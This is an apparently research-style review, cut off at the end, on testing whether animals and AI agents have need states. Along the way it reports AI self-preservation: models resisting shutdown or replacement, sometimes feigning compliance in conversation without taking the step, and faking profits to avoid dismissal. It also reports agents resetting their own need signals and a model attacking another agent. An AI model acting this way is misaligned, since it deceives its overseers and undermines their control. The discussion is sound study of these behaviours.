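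The reward did not favour this outcome. An agent that never reaches the goal can collect at most 0.75. Metoyer worked out routes for 200 layouts of each task and found that pressing the reset once or twice and then solving the task would earn at least 1.46 on every layout, even with discounting. The trained agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts, because they collected nearly all the satisfaction available but missed the larger reward for reaching the goal.

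Metoyer warns against saying that the agents learned to tamper. Their choices stayed close to random. A random agent would press the reset button on 14 per cent of steps. These agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew fast. They found the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent.

Metoyer's explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that an agent acting at random would hit the reset about 91 times in a full episode. This would keep its needs low without any skill, and the constant small rewards would obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Some other results fit this explanation. With rescaling on, agents that had only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding slow-growing needs raised that to 20, but also letting agents reset those needs themselves cut it to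 1. A penalty of 0.01 per press brought the count to 3, and a penalty of 0.1 restored it to 20. Metoyer had expected agents to keep pressing at 0.1, and this was one of the nine hypotheses, out of 23, that the data did not support.

Another failure didn't involve a reset. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents in DoorKey ended up picking up the key repeatedly. The sum above shows why this can't be worthwhile. Agents that did it at a still faster growth rate kept the need to grasp low, but their other needs stayed near the maximum, and they finished with a negative total reward. In the second task, only 1 of 80 agents still picked up the key repeatedly at the end of training, and it solved the task anyway. Both failures come from the learning algorithm, since a perfect planner with the same reward would have solved the task.

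The return of the need also made little difference. Agents whose needs never grew back first solved DoorKey after a median of 283,424 training steps, compared with 311,832 for agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step, a difference well within chance. The agents had been helped by a one-time reward for the key and the door, which is closer to rewarding intermediate steps than to hunger.

The "needs" of Metoyer's agents are numbers with no resource behind them. After an agent presses the reset, they grow back at their fixed rate whether or not the door is open, because nothing else in the task can raise them. In an animal, a trick that quiets thirst leaves the blood as salty as before, and the thirst builds up again. If a delivery robot could write "full" into its own gauge, its need signal would drop and it would stop looking for a charger, but its battery would still run flat. An experimenter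 who watched only the gauge and the behaviour would record a successful satiation, so the experimenter has to measure the battery itself at every step as well.

An agent that can lower its signal without meeting the need may still have a need state, just as a patient may have been hungry before a drug suppressed their appetite. But a drop in the signal is evidence of a met need only when something connects the two.

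### Context anxiety

A language model can process only so many tokens, the word-sized pieces into which it divides text, before its context window is full. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it believed its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left (*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2025). Cognition called this "context anxiety". Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop it, and the engineers had to repeat them at the end.

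A larger context window worked. Cognition switched on a test version with room for a million tokens but capped the model's use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally. Its apparent limit was now far above the real one.

Either a need state or a mistaken estimate would produce this result. If the model has a need state, the state builds up and makes it hurry when it seems to be running short of tokens, then fades when the shortage seems to end. A planner that merely tracks its remaining tokens would also do well to finish early when it expects to run out in the middle of a job, and would stop doing so when it thinks it has tokens to spare. Cognition found independent evidence of bad estimates: the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures. Both explanations also predict that the hurry would return with the smaller window. The full cycle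 would therefore not distinguish between them as long as the model was doing work for which the number of remaining tokens mattered.

Anthropic reports trying compaction, which is closer to a real satiation step because it frees up room by replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary. Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety could persist afterwards, so meeting the need did not reliably stop the behaviour. The team had to clear the window completely and start a fresh agent with a handover note. Perhaps the summary carried over signs of a long session, or the model kept misjudging how much room it had. Either would leave the signal high after the resource had recovered, the reverse of what Metoyer's reset did. The behaviour was largely gone in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic dropped the fresh starts.

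*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of the behaviour. It tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and every puzzle fitted comfortably within the models' limits. A panel of other language models checked the written reasoning for complaints such as "exceeds my capacity". Such complaints accompanied 73 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66 per cent of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11 per cent of those by Sonnet 4.5, the model that gave the behaviour its name.

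Afterwards the researchers asked each model how many tokens it had used. Models that had complained guessed 24 per cent too high, while those that had not complained guessed 19 per cent too low. In like-for-like comparisons, complaints were associated with accuracy about 15 percentage points lower and with correct answers 54 per cent longer. The longer answers fit poorly with a need state, because an agent short of tokens should use fewer of them.

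The study favours the mistaken-estimate explanation, but not decisively. The models made their guesses after finishing, so a model that had just written that a task was too big may have guessed to match. The main experiment also varied the size of the puzzle but kept the available room the same, so it neither created nor relieved a shortage.

Newer models still save room they don't need. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, let four models decide for themselves when to compact, with limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Normally the prompt told them to consider it only once they had used 85 per cent of their room. Without that line, some of them started far earlier:

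| Model | Limit (tokens) | First compaction, told to wait | First compaction, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | about 84% full | 29% full |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% full | 40% full |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | almost never | 16% full |

The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was less sensitive to the change. Early compaction lowered Kimi's and DeepSeek's scores at large limits by about 8 points compared with runs where the surrounding software controlled when to compact.

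A model that compacts its context when 84 per cent of the window is still free is not responding to a shortage in any ordinary sense. Devoto and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to do this in training, since developers train many models to keep things short and Kimi's training penalised overly long runs. If so, early compaction is a habit. The effect of a single line in the prompt also suggests this, although a person who agrees to wait for dinner may still be hungry. When the researchers warned the models that a 64,000-token limit was close, Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and gave its answer, while the others mostly compacted and carried on. Opus 5.5's response resembles Sonnet 4.5's hurry, except that Opus 5.5's window really was filling up.

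Long sessions like these already contain the cycle that the test requires, because the context window fills, compaction empties it, and it fills again. An experimenter could insert the same 500-token side task at each stage, always with at least 20,000 tokens free, and count the shortcuts the model takes. Before each side task, the experimenter would tell the model exactly how many tokens it has left and how many the task used last time. If the shortcuts then disappear, a mistaken estimate was causing them. If they still become more common as the window fills and less common after compaction, a mistaken estimate can't be the cause, because the model has the right figures and the task always fits.

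## Does the state compete with the agent's other objectives?

A robot that favours quick payment when its battery is low may be giving up very little. The competition test measures how much it will give up, and the natural unit is an exchange rate. An experimenter offers the robot a fixed top-up of Δ points of charge at the cost of some deliveries, and raises the cost until the robot accepts only half the time. If that cost is *g* when the battery is *s* points short of full, the exchange rate is

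*e*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) / Δ

Suppose the robot will give up 0.1 of a delivery for 10 points of charge when it is 20 points short, and 0.6 when it is 80 points short. It then gives up six times as much per point of charge, 0.06 of a delivery instead of 0.01. A robot that gave up 0.03 per point at every charge level would have a constant preference for charge, whereas hunger grows stronger as the shortage grows.

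If an agent gives up more of its other objectives for charge as its battery runs down, that isn't enough to show a need state, because a planner that merely tracks its charge also gives up more as its risk of running flat grows. The experimenter therefore has to measure the trade-off again with a battery swap guaranteed, which removes that risk.

### Rats on an electrified grid

*Animal Motivation* (Warden, 1931) reports an early attempt to measure several needs by how often a rat would cross electrified wire to meet them. The rat started in one box, and ten inches of wire separated it from a second box containing food, water or another rat. It first crossed four times with the current off and once with it on. For the next twenty minutes, the experimenter carried it back after each nibble of food and counted how often it crossed again. The shock was weak and the same for every rat.

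| Days without food | Average crossings in 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 18.1 |
| 6 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 7.9 |

Each group had twenty rats. At their peaks, thirsty rats crossed 20.4 times, rats seeking a mate 13.8 times and mothers returning to their litters 22.4 times. Rats with only a new place to explore crossed 6 times.

The fall in crossings after four days makes it harder to treat crossings as a measure of hunger. L. H. Warner, who ran these tests, noticed that the rats starved for eight days were very weak but still faced the food. They more often approached and touched the grid without crossing than the six-day rats did. Warner was tempted to conclude that they were as hungry as ever but less able to stand the shock. The amount of shock a rat will accept for food can fall because the shock has become harder to bear, even if the rat is no less hungry.

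The count records how many shocks a rat will take at one fixed strength. To find the strongest shock the rat would accept, experimenters would have to raise the shock until it stopped crossing. The counts also can't be compared directly between laboratory set-ups. In an earlier study with younger rats and a much higher voltage, Frances Holden found that crossings peaked at 40.3 in ten minutes, after only 36 hours without food.

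Warner also dropped a planned control in which hungry rats would have crossed to an empty box, because the difference between fed and starved rats seemed large enough without it. But starved rats may have crossed more because hunger made them restless. In the sex experiments, which included this control, male rats crossed 13.5 times to reach a female and 3 times when the box was empty.

Young and Brown point out in *Drives* that Warden defined a drive as the persistent goal-seeking behaviour itself, while most psychologists use the word for whatever inside the animal explains that behaviour. The crossings measure a drive directly on Warden's definition, but they are only indirect evidence of an internal state, so controls are needed to rule out other explanations.

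### Hunger against company

Warden refused to let rats choose between food and a mate because such a test has to arouse two states at once, each may alter the other, and nobody could say how much starvation equals how much sexual deprivation. But an experimenter studying competition wants to see how one state influences the other.

*Need-based prioritization of behavior* set up this choice for sixteen male mice. Each mouse lived in its own cage, and for twenty minutes the researchers gave it food pellets, a receptive female, or both. They scored its behaviour second by second. The same mice went through five conditions:

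- fed as usual
- 18 hours without food
- 48 hours without food
- fed, with light switching on the AgRP neurons, which drive food-seeking, throughout the test
- fed, with the light on for twenty minutes beforehand and off during the test

When both food and a female were present, the mice spent less time mating the longer they had fasted. Mice in every condition also ate less when the female was there. Without food in the cage, the mice spent about the same time mating however hungry they were, and those that had fasted for 48 hours mated more than they had when food was available.

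This last comparison is a control that Warden's experiment with starving rats lacked. If fasting had made the mice too weak to mate or uninterested in females, removing the food would not have restored mating. The hungry mice gave up mating only when they could eat instead.

The results fit Roy Wise's proposal that a motivational state multiplies the response to a cue, since with no food in the cage there is little for hunger to multiply. They also fit an animal that plans, which would gain nothing by skipping a mating when it could not eat. The study measured how the mice spent their time, which doesn't show how much food a mouse would give up for time with the female. A mouse can't eat and mate at once, and the researchers suspect that time also explains why a male intruder, unlike a female, hardly reduced how much the resident ate. Fights were short, which left time to eat. To measure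 the trade-off between food and mating, they would have had to vary how much food the mouse could earn for each minute away from the female.

When a mouse was alone with food, it ate about the same amount whether the light was on during the test or only before it, but when an intruder was there, the two treatments led to different choices. Mice with the light on throughout the test mated and fought less, and the female's presence reduced their eating less than in any other condition. Their sequences of behaviour also differed most from those of fed mice. These differences disappeared when there was no food in the cage.

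AgRP neurons normally fall quiet when food appears. Stimulating them with light that stays on prevents this, but stimulating them only before the meal does not. The researchers conclude that others should be cautious in using artificial stimulation to work out what neurons do.

The same caution applies to clamping. Suppose an engineer holds a robot's battery reading at "nearly empty" while the robot sits at the charger. The robot may turn down every job that day, and the engineer will calculate an enormous exchange rate. Because the reading never rises as the robot charges, this rate may be far higher than a drained battery would produce. A better test is to lower the reading once, let it respond normally from then on, and compare the robot's choices with those it makes when its battery is really low. The comparison must include a choice between objectives, because the mice's eating did not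 by itself reveal the difference.

Hunger also affected the mice through pathways other than these neurons. Females that had fasted for 48 hours were less receptive to males, but fed females whose neurons were activated by light were not. An experimenter who controls one internal signal may therefore control only part of the need.

### Would a language model walk into poison?

Language models can make trade-offs involving pain and pleasure that are only described to them. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models that some options in a game carried pain or pleasure of a stated intensity. Four of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, switched in at least one version from collecting points to avoiding pain or seeking pleasure once the intensity passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at any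 intensity. This is a sort of exchange rate, but it depends on a number in the prompt, and the models had no deficit of their own to correct.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents energy that could run out. Each agent lived on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and a food source gave 50. They told each agent in the prompt that it would die if its energy ran out, but never told it to survive.

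In one experiment, the agents had to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. Some had a safe path, while others had to cross a poison area, and their prompt included a warning that they would die soon after stepping on it.

| Model | Followed the instruction, safe path | Followed the instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
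| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |

The percentages are consistent with six runs per model and condition, so a fall from 100 to 33 per cent would mean four fewer runs with that outcome. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the agents have something like a survival instinct. The agents may instead have stayed out of the poison because they reasoned that a dead agent can't finish the job. But that reasoning would keep out an agent whose only objective is the treasure only if it thought the crossing was hopeless or expected more work afterwards. Otherwise it should go in, since staying out guarantees failure and going in might succeed. Some agents may have thought the crossing was hopeless. The models that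 always followed the instruction advanced 6.7 squares on average, about half as far as on the safe path, possibly because the poison stopped them.

The other possible explanation is imitation, and Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to it. Human text is full of reasoning about staying alive, so a model trained to continue it will tend to write about a character who avoids poison. Another of the researchers' experiments supports this. They put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of runs, but in only 17 per cent after they added a sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game.

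The paper takes the drop in attacks after a sentence was added as a hint that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct. The drop is at least as strong evidence against one, because the agents had equally little energy in both versions, and an added sentence would not remove a state that depended on the shortage. But the sentence may have led the model to doubt that the shortage was real. Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed no drop, attacking in half its runs with or without the sentence.

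Imitation is the best-supported of the three explanations, but it only explains where the behaviour came from. A copied fear of starvation could still work as a need state if it rose with the shortage and shaped the agent's choices. The treasure experiment can't show whether it did, because the danger came from the poison and not from low energy. To test this, an experiment could vary the agent's energy and let the agent give up task points for more. A second agent could finish the task, so that the first agent's death would not prevent its completion. The prompt would give energy a neutral name, to make the agent less likely to imitate stories about starvation.

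*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying the pressure. The researchers had four models act as a financial manager, told them that consecutive losses would get them dismissed, and had them report a company's results for five years. All four reported the two profitable years correctly. In the three years of losses that followed, they faked a profit in 35, 50 and then 70 per cent of runs on average. That looks like an agent giving up more honesty as dismissal approaches. But the losses always came in the same order, and a model that had faked one year's profit had a reason to fake the next, to keep its reports consistent. The study also had no comparison group whose jobs were safe, so the models may have faked profits because they predicted the board would want them.

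Lu and colleagues also found a direction in the models' activations that corresponds to a self-preserving character, and steering along it changed how often models chose harmful options. They suggest that models have picked up a human-like trait. A trait like this might explain why one model protects itself more than another, but a need state also has to rise and fall within the same model.

The newest evidence comes from *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 more recent models decisions about their own future, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand work to a replacement. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26 per cent of episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when the threat was deletion and 12 per cent when it was restriction. They resisted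 most often, in 69 per cent of episodes, when asked to give up access or computing power, the decision most like losing a resource.

The models gave up more of what the user wanted when they had more to lose. Zhang and colleagues attribute the incentive for self-preservation to the agent's objective rather than a survival instinct, since an agent that has been switched off can't pursue most goals. Their data slightly separate these two explanations. Only lowering the threat reduced resistance in which the agents mentioned their own fate, while four other changes reduced resistance in which they mentioned the task. However, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that cause its behaviour. In 43 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the log showed that it had never taken the step. A test of whether the state competes with other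 objectives should therefore count what the agent does.

### Several needs in one agent

An agent with more than one need has an exchange rate between each pair. In the rule by Keramati and Gutkin, which rewards an agent for reducing its overall drive, the designer's formula sets this rate. One version of the formula is

*D* = √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴)

where each *d* is the shortfall of one resource. A small top-up of resource *i* lowers *D* by 2*dᵢ*³ / *D* per unit, so the immediate exchange rate between two resources is (*dᵢ* / *dⱼ*)³. If the agent is 2 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, a sip of water is worth eight times as much as the same amount of food.

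Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, used this formula to compare two designs. The agents moved around a grid with four resources in different places. They had 30,000 steps to bring all four internal levels from 0.5 up to 5 and keep them there while each level steadily drained. One design had a single network, which learned from the fall in the combined drive. The other had four networks, each learning only from its own resource. Every network gave each possible move a value, and the agent added up the four values and took the move with the highest total:

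chosen move = the *a* with the largest *Q*₁(*a*) + *Q*₂(*a*) + *Q*₃(*a*) + *Q*₄(*a*)

The agent with four networks reached stable levels sooner. It also needed almost no random exploration, probably because each network was exposed to new places whenever another had more influence over the agent's actions.

Halfway through, the researchers clamped one level at 20, far above its target and beyond anything the agents had encountered. The four-network agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single-network agent lost control of its other three and did not clearly recover.

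The formula explains part of this. If nothing else is amiss, the single network earns a reward of 1 for closing a shortfall of 1 unit. With one level stuck 15 units from its target, *D* is already √(15⁴), or 225, and closing the same shortfall lowers it by only about 0.002, so one impossible need makes meeting the others almost worthless. In the other design, the network for the stuck level earned nothing, but the other three still earned their full rewards. The result therefore favours keeping the rewards separate, but it doesn't show how much the separate networks themselves contributed. It is also another reason to be cautious about clamping, since forcing one need signal to an extreme can distort how an agent weighs everything else.

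Later work has extended the idea in several directions. Yoshida and colleagues describe a follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, in which separate learners again compete over each action and do better than a single one in complex environments. Dulberg and colleagues had suggested replacing the plain sum with a learned referee. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) uses one. Four controllers each propose a movement, and the referee blends the proposals, giving controller *j* the weight

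*αⱼ* = e^(*pⱼ*) / (e^(*p*₁) + e^(*p*₂) + e^(*p*₃) + e^(*p*₄))

where *p* is a controller's priority at that moment. These controllers steady the agent, avoid things, approach things and explore. They are ways of moving, and they would amount to competing needs only if the level of some resource set their priorities.

A designer can also program an agent's needs by hand. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) has thirst, hunger and curiosity. The strength of each motivation depends on how far its level is from a set point of 0.5, and the robot is in one motivational state at a time. Testing how much of one need the robot gives up for another would mostly confirm that the program runs as written.

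### Competing needs or one plan?

The exchange rate rises with the shortfall in all of these designs, but it also does so in agents with a single objective, so other patterns are more informative. Metoyer, whose agents could reset their own needs, calculated how much the best possible policy would give up for a reset on a small grid. It would give up at most 0.011 when needs grew slowly and 0.035 when they grew four times as fast.

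| Pattern | One objective, charge only a means | One objective that includes charge | Separate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays more for charge as the battery falls | yes | yes, if charge is worth more near empty | yes |
| Still does so with a battery swap guaranteed | no | yes, if charge is worth more near empty | yes |
| Exchange rates contradict one another | no | no | possible |
| Dithers between two equally urgent needs | no | no | possible |

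The competition test requires the pattern in the second row. This pattern rules out ordinary planning for deliveries, but an agent that values a full battery for its own sake would also show it, and only its choices in unrelated contexts can distinguish it from an agent with a need state. None of the experiments on animals or language models has produced this pattern cleanly. A fed mouse with its AgRP neurons switched on gives up mating for food it doesn't need, but a planner with a gauge that wrongly reads low might do the same.

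The last two rows give evidence about how the agent is built. Suppose a robot will trade 1 unit of charge for 2 of memory, and 1 of memory for 3 of cooling. If one objective governs all its choices, it should trade 1 unit of charge for 6 of cooling. If it accepts only 4, with all its levels unchanged, no single objective explains the three trades.

Dithering can arise when an agent adds up values from learners that each expect to get their way next. A robot stands between a charger and a cooling station:

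| | Go to charger | Go to cooling station | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge learner | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Cooling learner | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Each learner gives waiting a value of 9, calculated as if the robot will set off for that learner's own station a moment later. The robot therefore waits, and it keeps waiting as long as the two needs stay equal. A planner with one objective would pick a station, because waiting only delays both trips. A badly trained single network can also dither, so an experimenter who sees a robot stuck between two stations should first check that it moves promptly when only one need is pressing.

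## Does the state outlast its trigger and the episode?

Suppose the delivery robot turns down well-paid jobs whenever its low-battery light is on, and a technician unscrews the bulb while the battery is still low. If the robot goes straight back to the well-paid jobs, it was responding to the light and not to the low battery.

"Persistence" covers this case and two harder ones. A state can outlast the cue that raised it, so that the robot behaves the same way without the bulb. It can survive a change of task, so that a robot whose battery ran low on its rounds still chooses differently at the sorting bench. Or it can survive a reset, when the robot restarts and a new episode begins. A state may persist in one of these ways but not the others. If the robot's software keeps battery warnings inside the delivery program, they won't affect its choices at the bench. If the robot loses its memory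 at each restart but reads its gauge as it starts up, its choices will look the same before and after, even though the state didn't survive the reset.

A need state should also end when the need does, so an experimenter has to remove the cue and the shortage at different times:

| Situation | Need state | Response to the light | After-effect that fades by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on, battery low | strong | strong | strong |
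| Light removed, battery still low | strong | gone | fading |
| Light removed, battery charged | gone | gone | fading |

### Hunger after the laser goes off

The activity of AgRP neurons drops when a hungry mouse finds food, yet the mouse goes on to eat a meal. Chen and colleagues reproduced this sequence in 2016. They stimulated the neurons of well-fed mice with a laser for an hour in a chamber without food, and provided food only after switching the laser off. The mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a 30-minute wait between stimulation and food reduced the effect only modestly. The mice also worked for food once the laser was off, pressing the food lever 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times.

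The cells seem unlikely to have kept firing, though the researchers didn't record them during these sessions. In earlier recordings, which used about five minutes of stimulation, 31 of 33 cells returned to their normal rate as soon as the stimulation ended. In these sessions, the arrival of food would have quietened any cells that hadn't.

Stimulating thirst neurons, by contrast, had no lasting effect on drinking. When Chen and colleagues stimulated these neurons in mice that had water in front of them, the mice licked 508 times, compared with 3 for controls. An hour of the same stimulation before the mice had water did not change how much they drank later.

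Thirst is a clear example of a need state, so a state can qualify without persisting after its trigger stops. In a mouse that lacks water, signals in the blood keep the thirst neurons active, so the brain has little need to store the thirst elsewhere. The stimulated mice needed neither food nor water, so the thirst that ended with the laser matched their condition better than the hunger that continued. The experiment shows that a mouse's brain can sustain hunger for a while without its trigger, but it can't show that hunger lasts as long as the need for food, because these mice didn't need food.

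In *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019) traced the hunger that outlasts AgRP neuron stimulation to neuropeptide Y, a molecule these neurons release. They turned the stimulating laser on and off every two minutes with food always available. Ordinary mice ate as much with the laser off as with it on. Mice without neuropeptide Y stopped eating within seconds of the laser going off, and restoring the molecule only in AgRP neurons brought the lasting hunger back.

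They estimated that the signal takes about 4 minutes to build up and 47 minutes to decay. If 47 minutes is the time constant of an exponential, the hunger left after *t* minutes is

*h*(*t*) = *h*(0) × e^(−*t*/47)

which gives 53 per cent after half an hour and 28 per cent after an hour. A mouse that finished its meal in 20 minutes would still have 65 per cent of its hunger, so something has to end the state before it fades.

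*Competition between stochastic neuropeptide signals calibrates the rate of satiation* describes a possible way for a need state to outlast its trigger. AgRP neuron activity lowers the level of a messenger molecule, cAMP, in certain neurons further along the circuit. POMC neurons oppose this effect by raising cAMP in the same neurons. The drops in cAMP after AgRP stimulation were larger and lasted longer in fasted mice than in fed ones, so the signal's duration depends partly on the animal's need for food.

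In the 2016 study, mice that had a single stimulated session with an unfamiliar kind of pellet overate those pellets for days afterward in sessions without stimulation. The overeating stopped after the mice spent a night with the same pellets in their home cage. The mice had learned something about the pellets, but an experimenter who saw only the later sessions could easily mistake the effect for lasting hunger.

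### Flies and hens

*Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* measured how close each fly kept to the wall of an arena one centimetre across, and how far it walked in ten minutes. Male flies that had spent two days with water but no food walked more and kept closer to the wall. After a day back on food, both measures moved towards their starting values, though wall-following didn't fully recover.

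Those flies were still starving while they were in the arena, so the change hadn't outlasted its trigger. It lasted as long as the shortage and mostly ended with it, as a need state should. Tapping the arena sharply on a table is a better test of whether a state outlasts its trigger, because the tapping ended before the recording began. The flies kept closer to the wall straight afterwards and were back to normal half an hour later. This after-effect faded by itself and wasn't caused by a shortage.

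The same study provides only weak evidence for generalization. Isolation, hunger and lost sleep all sent flies towards the wall, but the researchers concede that the arena itself may explain much of the similarity. A fly has little else to do in a bare one-centimetre disc. Wall-following also can't show which need a fly has if several needs produce it.

Paul, Edgar and colleagues (2018), in *Examining affective structure in chickens*, tried to measure persistence and generalization together. Their box had two red chambers and two yellow ones, and one chamber of each colour had stripes. Each hen repeatedly met something unpleasant in one chamber, while nothing happened in the chamber with the same pattern but the other colour. The unpleasant stimulus was puffs of air, sprays of water, a robotic snake or recorded alarm calls, with twelve hens assigned to each. The hens could then walk freely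 for ten minutes a day.

The snake and the alarm calls had no reliable effect. Hens avoided the air-puff chamber for two test days and the water-spray chamber for three, and on those days the share of time they spent in it fell by roughly 20 percentage points. Paul and colleagues conclude that the aversion to water lasted slightly longer, although it was no stronger at first. But they compared each day's behaviour with the same hens' earlier behaviour and didn't compare the two groups directly, and one bird was missing from the air-puff group on the third day. The hens also had reminder sessions up to 90 minutes before every test, so the results don't measure how long the effect of a single experience lasts.

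The evidence for generalization was mixed. Hens given air puffs avoided the neighbouring chamber of the same colour, but only on the third day, when they no longer clearly avoided the original one. Nobody had deprived these hens of anything, and they were probably just remembering a place from day to day. Testing them in an unfamiliar pen would help, because a mood would still affect them there, unlike an aversion to red stripes.

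### What can carry a state forward

An artificial agent can keep a state in several places, and a reset doesn't clear all of them.

| Carrier | What it preserves | What erases it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | habits and tendencies from training, or from learning on the job | retraining, or loading an older copy |
| Recurrent activity (numbers that a network feeds back into itself) | a running summary of recent inputs | a restart, or clearing the network between episodes |
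| Text in the context window | the readings, reasoning and actions written so far | a new conversation, or software that cuts or summarises the text |
| Notes in external memory | whatever the agent or its software wrote down | deleting the notes |

A language model's weights, its adjustable numbers, usually stay fixed while it works, so they can hold a general tendency to worry about batteries but not the fact that today's battery is low. According to *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), observations, tool results and intermediate reasoning are lost when a session ends. Open files and half-finished plans also disappear unless the software has saved them elsewhere, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026).

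Newer designs save a lot of information. In *FlowState* (2026), the surrounding software stores earlier requests and what the agent established while handling them. It keeps this store outside the model's context and builds an index with a name and short summary for each item. A record of a low battery on Monday could stay in the store until Friday without affecting the agent, if nothing in Friday's work led the agent to look it up.

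The battery also belongs on the list, because a robot that restarts with an empty memory and a low battery can read the gauge again. To test whether the robot itself carried a state across the reset, the experimenter has to keep it from reading the gauge.

### Stored, or worked out again at every step?

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each call to a language model starts from scratch, and the model has only the information in its context window. Some researchers conclude from this that a model is never in a lasting state and only repeatedly works out what should come next.

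Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. They asked a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. Then, in separate runs, they asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If the model settles on a number before it hears the question, its chances of answering yes must add up to one:

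*P*(yes to 1) + *P*(yes to 2) + … + *P*(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, because they almost always answered no. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, which looks like a pass, but it scored 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. (A total of one wouldn't prove much anyway. A model that answered yes at random one time in ten would get it.)

Those models are from 2024 and 2025, but the problem remains. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT hosted five guessing games and said each time that it had picked a number. When asked for the number later, it made one up in four games and said in the other that it had forgotten. The proposed fix stores the number outside the model.

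A secret number is unusually hard for a model to keep because nothing in the transcript determines it, but the model can get a battery level from the last reading whenever it needs to. So an agent that can't hold a number in mind might still respond to a low battery at every step of a long job.

Write *o*ₜ for what the agent observes at step *t* and *x*ₜ for its internal state. An agent that stores its state updates the previous one:

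*x*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

An agent that recomputes its state goes back to the whole record:

*x*ₜ = *g*(*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ)

Given the same starting point, the two agents can always behave identically, because applying *f* repeatedly also turns the full list of observations into a state. An experimenter can separate them by changing *x* for one step. In the first agent, the change feeds into the next step and lasts until new observations correct it, while in the second it's gone at the next step. Chen and colleagues made this kind of change with a laser, and hunger persisted afterwards in ordinary mice but vanished in mice without neuropeptide Y.

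Thirst vanished as well, which is a good reason not to treat recomputation as a failure. Thirst apparently needs constant refreshing from the state of the body, yet a thirsty animal is still in a lasting state even though its brain keeps checking its blood. A language model that keeps checking its transcript is in a similar position. The two cases differ once the need is met. Blood changes when the water reaches it, but an old line about a low battery stays in the transcript after the battery is full, so the model's state will end on time only if the model gives more weight to a newer reading.

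Most language models are transformers, which save some intermediate results for each token and can look them up later in the conversation through a mechanism called attention. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found no continuously active emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they suggest that the model could retrieve an emotional state from these saved results when it becomes relevant.

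Earlier turns in a conversation affect a model's later activations. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how far the activations rotate when a conversation switches from showing some behaviour to not showing it. They mostly rotated less than the usual separation between activations with and without the behaviour, as if the earlier behaviour were still influencing them. However, the old text was still in the context window, so the model could have either stored the state or recomputed it from that text.

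A researcher could steer a model for a single turn, stop, and count how many turns pass before its choices return to normal. The effect might persist through the words the model wrote while steered, or through the results saved in its key-value cache. The researcher should therefore repeat the test once with those words replaced by neutral ones, and once with the cache recalculated from the text without steering.

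An agent that recomputes its state from the transcript can keep that state after a warning light turns off or the task changes. Recomputation is a serious objection only to the claim that the state survives a reset, because once somebody clears the transcript, the agent needs a gauge or a note to work out its state again.

### Can a note carry a need?

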